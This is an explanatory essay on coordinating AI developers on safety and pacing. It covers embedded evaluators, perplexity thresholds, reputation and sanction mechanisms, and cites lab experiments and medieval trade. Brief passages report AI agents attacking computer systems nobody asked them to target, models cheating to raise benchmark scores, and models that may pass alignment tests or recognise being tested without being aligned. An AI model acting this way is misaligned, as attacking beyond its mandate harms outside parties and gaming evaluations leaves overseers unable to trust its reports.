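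Safety effort has no agreed measure. Cotra observes that companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. When a model scores well on a test of alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to pass. The problem may get worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current auditing methods to degrade and models to become more aware of being tested, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

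Incidents come to light quickly when they harm an outsider. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against treating this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that tests of hacking ability are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because developers run them many thousands of times on models with reduced safeguards. A company that tests a lot could therefore have more incidents than one that tests little, which is another reason an incident is weak evidence of carelessness. Companies would also have a reason to conceal incidents if rivals punished every one.

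### Evaluators inside the company

The evaluators that Anthropic pledged to admit in September 2026 are meant to see what rivals cannot. Amodei called them the key step in verifying any commitment on pacing. They are to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. They could detect breaches considerably sooner, because they would no longer have to wait for a release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise judged periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release.

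Placing evaluators inside AI companies has a precedent in banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is probably that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, while AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

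Anthropic first announced a partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work but would prefer pooled or government funding.

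On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to those redactions. Other evaluators have less access. Those on the lowest of three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

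METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed came from a separate project that began before the pledge, but it shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others a roadmap. Anthropic thus most wants to keep the evidence from the companies that would have to respond to a breach. An evaluator can still publish its verdict without the evidence, but the value of its monitoring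 then depends on how much rivals trust its judgement.

Even reviewers with deep access may not reach a clear verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this sixteen weeks after that date. Rivals that had agreed to respond when a developer crossed a threshold would have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough to act on.

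OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" in September, and its agreements of 16 November cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The most important task for a cooperative norm is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but according to thezvi, none of the four is assigned to do this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, which is narrower than the study it proposed. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

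Both companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. Reuters reported that they have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to apply the same standard to two rivals.

### Perplexity as a common measure

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI stated that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In September, for example, it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". In the assurance game, this corresponds to a developer choosing care without a good estimate of how likely its rival is to do the same.

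OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It considers perplexity the most promising basis for the thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that come next in the passage, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens is about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

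OpenAI had published its own scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which acknowledged that the scores would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The scores come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics at about 0.76. A developer can calculate the score as soon as it has trained a base model, so the measure could give warning well before a release. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a count of chips would miss.

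Comparing scores between companies is difficult, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total −log(probability) of 190. If one company's method splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their models score 0.76 and 0.95 per token, respectively. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which solves this part of the problem.

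Microsoft has published the only direct comparison so far. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the test set, which Suleyman called a special case. Anthropic had published no scores by then. thezvi thinks securities law may have prevented this, since Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

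The choice of test text also affects the score. A company whose training data resembles OpenAI's code will do better on that code than an equally capable rival with different data. If OpenAI published the test set for everyone to use, a developer could train on it and get a low score without a better model. A developer trying to stay under a capability limit would instead have an incentive to submit a weaker model than its best.

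A limit on perplexity would also let developers keep racing without breaching it, because the score describes a model after its initial training on text and misses what developers add afterwards, such as the ability to reason at length before answering. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

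Embedded evaluators could solve some of these problems. An outside body, perhaps the industry's planned standards body, could keep a test set secret, and the evaluators could run it on every company's internal models. Rivals could then compare the results without seeing the models. The evaluators would still have to make sure that each company had shown them its best model.

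## Reputation as a source of compliance

An evaluator's finding restrains a developer only if somebody acts on it. In the models so far, the rival responds to a breach by racing. Researchers can also turn down jobs, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can withhold funding. All of them rely on the developer's reputation, which is what others expect of its future conduct based on its past conduct.

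Reputation can work through two mechanisms. With direct reputation, a partner remembers how the developer treated it. If OpenAI broke an agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic would trust it less next time, and under a grim trigger, the extreme case, Anthropic would never cooperate with it again. With indirect reciprocity, third parties reward or shun a developer based on what they have heard about how it treated others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as the difference between individual memory and a group's collective memory. Indirect reciprocity can deter more, because a developer that cheats loses everyone's goodwill at once, but it depends on news spreading and on people judging it correctly.

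### Image scoring and standing

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, modelled a population in which random pairs meet and one member of each pair can help the other. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. Everyone has a public image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when they help and drops by one when they refuse. Each player helps only those whose score reaches some minimum, and players with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In one simulation, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, 100 players had an average of only 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of 0 or more and refused everyone else.

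Cooperation of this kind requires that the probability of knowing another player's score exceed *c*/*b*, which is 10 percent in the simulation. Roughly, a player who refuses to help saves *c* now but loses *b* later if the next potential helper has heard about the refusal. The same reasoning applies to developers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains an extra 2 by racing against a careful rival. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of hearing about the breach, their response must lower the developer's payoff by more than 4 to deter it.

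Nowak and Sigmund also found that cooperation rises and falls when offspring occasionally adopt a new strategy. Players who help everyone become more common among those who discriminate, defectors then exploit these unconditional helpers, and discriminators eventually return.

A more basic flaw in image scoring is that shunning a cheat damages the shunner's own reputation. If Carl has cheated everyone and Ann refuses to help him, her score drops exactly as if she had refused an honest person, so others may then refuse her. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to help by mistake.

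The economist Robert Sugden's standing rule fixes this problem. Everyone starts in good standing, and a person loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect the refuser's own standing, so Ann keeps hers.

However, people do not reliably apply the better rule, standing. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which one player in each group had secret instructions always to refuse help. Participants who turned this player down were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing would allow. Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge Ann's refusal to help Carl, an observer must know whether Carl deserved it, which depends on whether Carl's own refusals were justified, and so on. Image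 scoring, which keeps a running total, is less precise but still works when the record has gaps. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports scenario experiments in which people judged a justified refusal to be neither good nor bad, whereas theory says cooperation is stable only if they judge it to be good.

Any norm of pacing has this problem. A developer that resumed training because a rival had broken the norm would be within its rights, but many outsiders would see only another company that had broken its promise. They would need to know who broke the norm first to apply the standing rule.

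### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case of indirect reciprocity in business is that of the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on overseas agents who could easily steal from them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economist Avner Greif (1989) used their letters, many of which survived in a Cairo synagogue, to argue that the merchants formed a coalition based on reputation. Members hired one another as agents, shared news of misconduct, and jointly shunned any agent who had cheated one of them. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing his business with all the others. In Greif's later work, the coalition also had a version of the standing rule, since an agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself.

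The historians Edwards and Ogilvie called this account untenable in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argued that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accepted that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements informally.

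Greif's first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reported that less than one percent of the documents' content concerns legal activity, and that the traders used the legal system mainly for matters other than trade. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, maintained that a shared reputation mechanism was particularly important among the Maghribis, while the merchants of Genoa relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent. By then the two sides were somewhat closer. The 2012 version of his critics' paper, as quoted on Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, found too little evidence to determine how important the courts were and described them as a last resort alongside reputation.

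Counting documents probably cannot settle the dispute. A court that traders rarely use can still deter fraud because both parties know it exists, and an effective threat of collective shunning will also leave few examples of anyone being shunned. The case makes it plausible that shared reputation can discipline a close community whose members write to each other constantly, but it does not show that reputation could have done so without legal backing.

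### A judge with no power to collect

The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how a judge could help reputation keep traders honest even when they seldom meet the same partner twice. In their model, based on the medieval fairs of Champagne, each trader can pay the judge a fee before a deal to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who paid the fee and was then cheated can complain, and the judge awards damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but records unpaid judgments and reports them to later partners who ask. Traders have a reason to ask, because those who don't cannot complain if they are cheated, which makes them easy victims.

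The earlier payoffs show why a cheat would pay voluntarily. Cheating an honest partner brings an extra 2, so damages *J* of at least 2 remove the temptation. A trader with a clean record earns 3 minus the fee *Q* in each later round. One with an unpaid judgment earns only 1, because partners who know about it will not deal honestly with him. He pays if the clean record is worth more to him than the damages. Both conditions hold when

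*w*(2 − *Q*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *J* ≥ 2,

where *w* is the continuation weight. With a weight of 0.57, the fee can be no higher than about 0.49. Complaining must also cost the victim less than the damages.

The judge solves much of the information problem that makes the standing rule unworkable. A trader only has to ask whether a stranger has an unpaid judgment against him, rather than trace the stranger's history, and a cheat can restore his reputation by paying. An outside body could keep a similar record of unresolved findings against AI developers, even if it had no power to fine them.

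Champagne traders and Maghribi merchants avoided cheats for their own protection, since someone who had robbed one partner might rob the next. By contrast, a customer of an AI developer that skips safety work may get a better model sooner, while everyone shares the added risk of disaster. That customer therefore has much less reason to check the developer's record.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that markets reward responsible developers. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some good practice, which he calls X. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He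 calls this the race to the top and considers it a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure, which he agrees can drive a race to the bottom.

The argument works only if outsiders can see whether a company follows the practice, and enough of them care about it to change where they work or what they buy. Rivals must then copy the substance of the practice as well as its name.

### What outsiders can see

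Laboratory experiments suggest that people cooperate much more when others can see what they do. In a public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a common pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally among everyone, so each does best by letting the others pay. Milinski reports that participants gave much more when their pseudonym would carry over to a second game, where others could reward them, than when it would not. In another experiment, contributions collapsed once players learned that no more rounds of the second game would follow. By analogy, a race to the top should improve the conduct that outsiders connect with a company's name but do little for conduct they cannot see.

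Two projects have scored developers on what outsiders can see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their colleagues. Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

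The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains containing 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and graded against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

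| Company | White House indicators met | Index score (A is 4.0) | Index grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | did not sign | 0.65 | F | F |
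| DeepSeek | did not sign | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including loss of control. The industry is weakest in this domain, which is also the closest to the shared hazard that a cooperative norm is meant to limit.

Both projects partly measure how much companies disclose. In the White House study, a low score means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), but some of them barely develop models, and others may have kept quiet for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

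AI developers may be disclosing less. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic measure of what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. New criteria and newly included companies may explain some of the drop.

Outsiders can judge released models more easily, because they can test them without the developer's help. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of one set of tests, compared with 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also hopes for a race to the top. A tracker like this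 could plausibly start such a race over how released models behave, but outsiders can't use it to tell how fast a company is training its next model.

### Staff, customers and investors

Neither set of scores comes with data on hiring, sales or funding, so neither shows that a low score harms a company. The most direct evidence that audiences care is Amodei's first-hand account of recruitment. However, he heads the company that the argument favours, and he gives no figures for how many recruits cited a practice or how often a rival then adopted it.

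Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out another weakness. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite X because they think the company wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the dynamic's effects are usually good, but if rivals discovered the exaggeration, they would have less reason to keep up the practice.

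Investors' motives are just as hard to isolate. Anthropic, which has the highest Index score, sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had also just released a new model for the hardest tasks, as Zvi noted that week in *AI #195*, so a successful sale would not show that investors were paying for safety.

Customers can punish restraint as well. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In the White House study, all 16 companies published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

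### Real and cosmetic copying

Developers copy each other's practices. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, though Mowshowitz judges that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. Five of the nine companies in the Index have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers found many of these frameworks weak. Few contain numerical thresholds, OpenAI's leadership can override its own safety advisory group, and xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act on a breach.

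High scores are also weak evidence that reputation changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, met 74 percent of the White House indicators on average, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but companies that already had good practices may also have been more willing to join. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies that signed first may have scored higher for a similar reason. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed because of those commitments.

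Companies can also follow one another in retreating from safety commitments. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

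Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, and the reviewers warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. Such conditions are acceptable in principle, because a cooperative norm is a conditional promise and the standing rule excuses a developer that stops cooperating with a defector. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short, and no one fills the role of the Champagne judge, so outsiders cannot distinguish a justified response from an excuse.

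### Whether leading speeds the race

Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy. A leading company has more influence over others, but by staying ahead it also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence. He thinks the first does not make up for the second, because even the best current practices seem to him badly inadequate. He also argues that the need for influence is a weaker reason to stay in front than it first appears, since Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

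The value of the bargain depends on which practices spread. A leading developer gives up relatively little of its lead by publishing a risk report or admitting evaluators. If it slows down, it loses the lead and some of the influence that was supposed to make others follow. Reputation is therefore likely to spread safety work more easily than slower development. In Gan's model, more safety work alone lowers the probability of catastrophe far less than the same work combined with a common rule on speed.

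## Sanctions, who imposes them and at what cost

Reputation does little to deter a breach that customers and recruits don't mind, so a norm of pacing probably needs sanctions too. A sanction is a penalty that others impose, or a benefit they withhold, because a developer broke the norm. There are four broad kinds of sanctions, which differ mainly in the burden they place on whoever imposes them.

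A developer that sees a rival racing can permanently end its own restraint, a strategy called the grim trigger. It needs nobody's permission, but it also ends the cooperation it wanted to protect. Exclusion shuts the offender out of something the group shares, while the other members keep following the norm. The Maghribi traders are said to have shunned dishonest agents in this way. Exclusion hurts only if the group has something the offender wants. In costly punishment, the punisher pays to make the offender worse off, for instance by funding an investigation into its conduct. A court, regulator or other authority can impose a penalty that the offender cannot refuse, with taxpayers or members sharing the cost of enforcement.

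### Punishment in the laboratory

Economists have studied costly punishment most closely. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them into a joint project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group got back 1.6 tokens but the contributor got only 0.4.

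Everyone played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version with punishment, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same player cost 30. Because everyone knew when the game would end, selfish players should never have paid to punish, so nobody should have contributed. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different.

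| Groups | Rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | All | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New members every round | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | All | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same members throughout | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the average, and punished them more the further they fell short. In groups that stayed together, 89 percent of sanctions against people who had held something back led the target to give more in the next round.

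Punishment was expensive at first, since both the punisher and the target lost money. The groups that stayed together earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the tenth. The groups with changing members earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

In the changing groups, a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the target again, so any improvement in the target's behavior benefited strangers. An earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), linked the willingness to punish to anger, which grew with the free rider's shortfall. In a further experiment the two economists published in 2002, cooperation again flourished when people could punish and broke down when they could not.

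Whether punishment leaves a group better off depends heavily on the circumstances. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but it lowered the groups' efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. In a second wave, which repeated each condition 8 to 12 times, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could communicate.

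### Punishing the cooperators

Punishers sometimes target cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders.

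| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions. When punishment was possible, players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive. Players who had just been punished often punished high contributors in the next round, presumably because high contributors were the most likely to have punished them.

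Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal sanctions work better alongside effective legal institutions than as a substitute for them. A comparison of sixteen student groups can't establish that good courts cause better-aimed punishment, but the result is evidence against the idea that developers could rely on punishing each other where the law is absent.

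Punishment can also uphold a rule that benefits nobody. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment with games in which contributing did not help the group. Letting players punish each other still raised average contributions from 1.6 to 5.6 in one version and from 0.7 to 3.4 in another. Developers who can sanction each other could likewise enforce an understanding that nobody talks about incidents.

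### Choosing a group that can punish

People who have a choice may avoid a group that can punish them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in a 2006 experiment, which *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes in detail. Seven populations of 12 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to make another member lose three tokens or gain one.

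The share of players choosing the sanctioning group rose from 37 percent in the first round to 93 percent in the last. Over all rounds, its members contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 2.9 in the other group. The change began with a minority, about 13 percent of all players, who joined the sanctioning group in the first round, contributed a lot and punished those who didn't. Punishment at first kept earnings in this group below those in the other group. From the fifth round, its high contributors earned more than the other group's free riders, who began to move. More than a quarter of those who moved went from contributing nothing in one round to contributing everything in the next.

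*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players ended up in the sanctioning group. Members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more in the last round in either Oxford or Warsaw.

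A few strict developers might similarly set up a body that can sanction its members, and the rest might join once they saw those members doing better. But the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the developers' problem, which is that outsiders can benefit from members' restraint and also harm them. In the experiment, each group's project paid only that group's own members, so outsiders neither benefited from the cooperators nor harmed them. A developer outside a pacing agreement benefits from its members' restraint, can take their customers and exposes them to the risks of its own AI. Members may therefore never do better than outsiders, however well they cooperate.

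### From students to companies

These experiments isolate causes well. Contributions among the same participants jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. But the size of the effects is a poor guide to how companies would behave. The Zurich students earned about $32 each for two hours, and many punished because they were angry. A board deciding whether to act against a rival has lawyers, shareholders and months to calm down, so it may be less willing to punish at a loss. On the other hand, companies face the same rivals for years and can profit from a reputation for retaliating, which the Zurich design deliberately ruled out.

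Students are also an unusual population. Bortolotti et al. (2015) cite studies in which students cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than white-collar workers and bicycle messengers did. They also list several experiments with managers, who are more like the people who run companies, but a manager playing for her own money is not deciding on behalf of a firm.

The laboratory experiments probably make punishment look more effective than it would be among developers, because the players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas developers have to rely on ambiguous signals. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* reports an experiment in which 252 people could punish by consensus. The punishment did not increase cooperation when players received noisy information about each other's choices.

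The players also did not know who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. A developer that accuses a rival or cancels a contract usually can't hide it. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have a wide range of punishment strategies.

### Who pays to punish

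Suppose one of six developers breaks a norm. A sanction would bring it back into line, which is worth 0.8 to each of the other five, or 4 in total. Imposing the sanction costs 2. If one of the five imposed it, the group would gain 2 overall, but the one that acted would lose 1.2, so nobody acts. If the sanction cost only 0.5, each would be willing to act alone but would still prefer that someone else did. Economists call this second-order free riding. Enforcement is a shared good separate from the norm itself, so a developer can follow the norm and still leave enforcement to the others.

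One solution is for people to pay into a shared punishment fund before anyone knows who will break the norm. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) compared this pooled punishment with punishment between peers. They divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 populations of 12 to 14 people. In each of 50 rounds, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with pooled punishment, and sitting out. In any game, a player could give up 1 unit so that the others in that game would share 3. In the pooled version, players could also pay 0.5 into the fund in advance, and each payment added 1 to the fine for every offender.

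In nine populations, the fund fined only players who had given nothing to the others, and pooled punishment never became established. Players who helped the others could skip the 0.5 fee without being fined. In the other nine populations, the fund also fined anyone who had not paid into it, and pooled punishment became established in six. If 12 people play this version and 11 pay the fee, the one who doesn't saves 0.5 but loses 11.

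When everyone cooperates, players who all support the fund earn 1.5 per round, compared with 2 under peer punishment, because they pay for the fund every round. But under peer punishment, if nobody cheats, nobody can tell which members would punish a cheater, so willing punishers can gradually disappear unnoticed. With the fund, members can see at once when someone hasn't paid the fee.

Fining those who don't pay is an example of a metanorm, a term the political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced in 1986 for a rule that members must punish both offenders and those who fail to punish them. A metanorm raises the same problem again, since someone must punish the members who didn't punish. It also requires everyone to know who had a duty to act and whether they did. Among developers, this would be hard to establish for an informal sanction such as declining to share research, but easy for a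 membership fee.

A third solution is to reward the punisher. In the example above, the other four careful developers could each contribute 0.4 towards the cost of 2. The punisher would then come out 0.4 ahead, and so would each of the four. Each would still be tempted to let the others pay, but would have to contribute only 0.4 instead of 2. A better reputation is a less costly reward, but the experiments on standing showed that people don't reliably approve of a justified refusal to cooperate. Sustaining a norm through rewards in general is also expensive, because members must keep rewarding everyone who complies, whereas a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. When Gürerk offered players a group that could reward but not punish, cooperation in that group started fairly high and then declined.

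The burden of punishing may also shrink by itself. In the last ten rounds of the 2006 experiment, few members still needed punishing, so high contributors who punished earned under 2 percent less than those who did not. A norm among developers is most vulnerable early on, when breaches are common and only a few companies are prepared to act.

### Sanctions within the developers' reach

| Sanction | Who can impose it | Cost to the punisher | Use by December 2026 |
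|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing restraint | Any rival | Loses the benefits of mutual care and adds to the hazard | Four developers had weakened pledges to pause, but none is known to have done so to punish a breach |
| Withholding safety or security information | Rivals that share it | Makes an accident or theft at the offender more likely | No known case |
| Refusing computing capacity or contracts | Chip makers, cloud companies, customers | Lost sales, or a worse product | Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract, but for insisting on limits |
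| Public accusation | Rivals, staff, evaluators, campaigners | Retaliation, loss of access or loss of a job | Common among outsiders and former staff |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The other members | The body loses fees and a member it could observe | No known case |
| Fines | Regulators and courts, if a law requires the conduct | Public money and staff | None under the White House Accord, whose steps are voluntary |

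The sanctions easiest for developers to use tend to be weak or to backfire. Withholding a security warning from a rival punishes it by making its models easier to steal, and a thief with those models would threaten everyone. A company expelled from a group of developers can keep racing with fewer people watching. Expulsion would probably deter more if members shared something hard to replace, such as a common test set or joint insurance.

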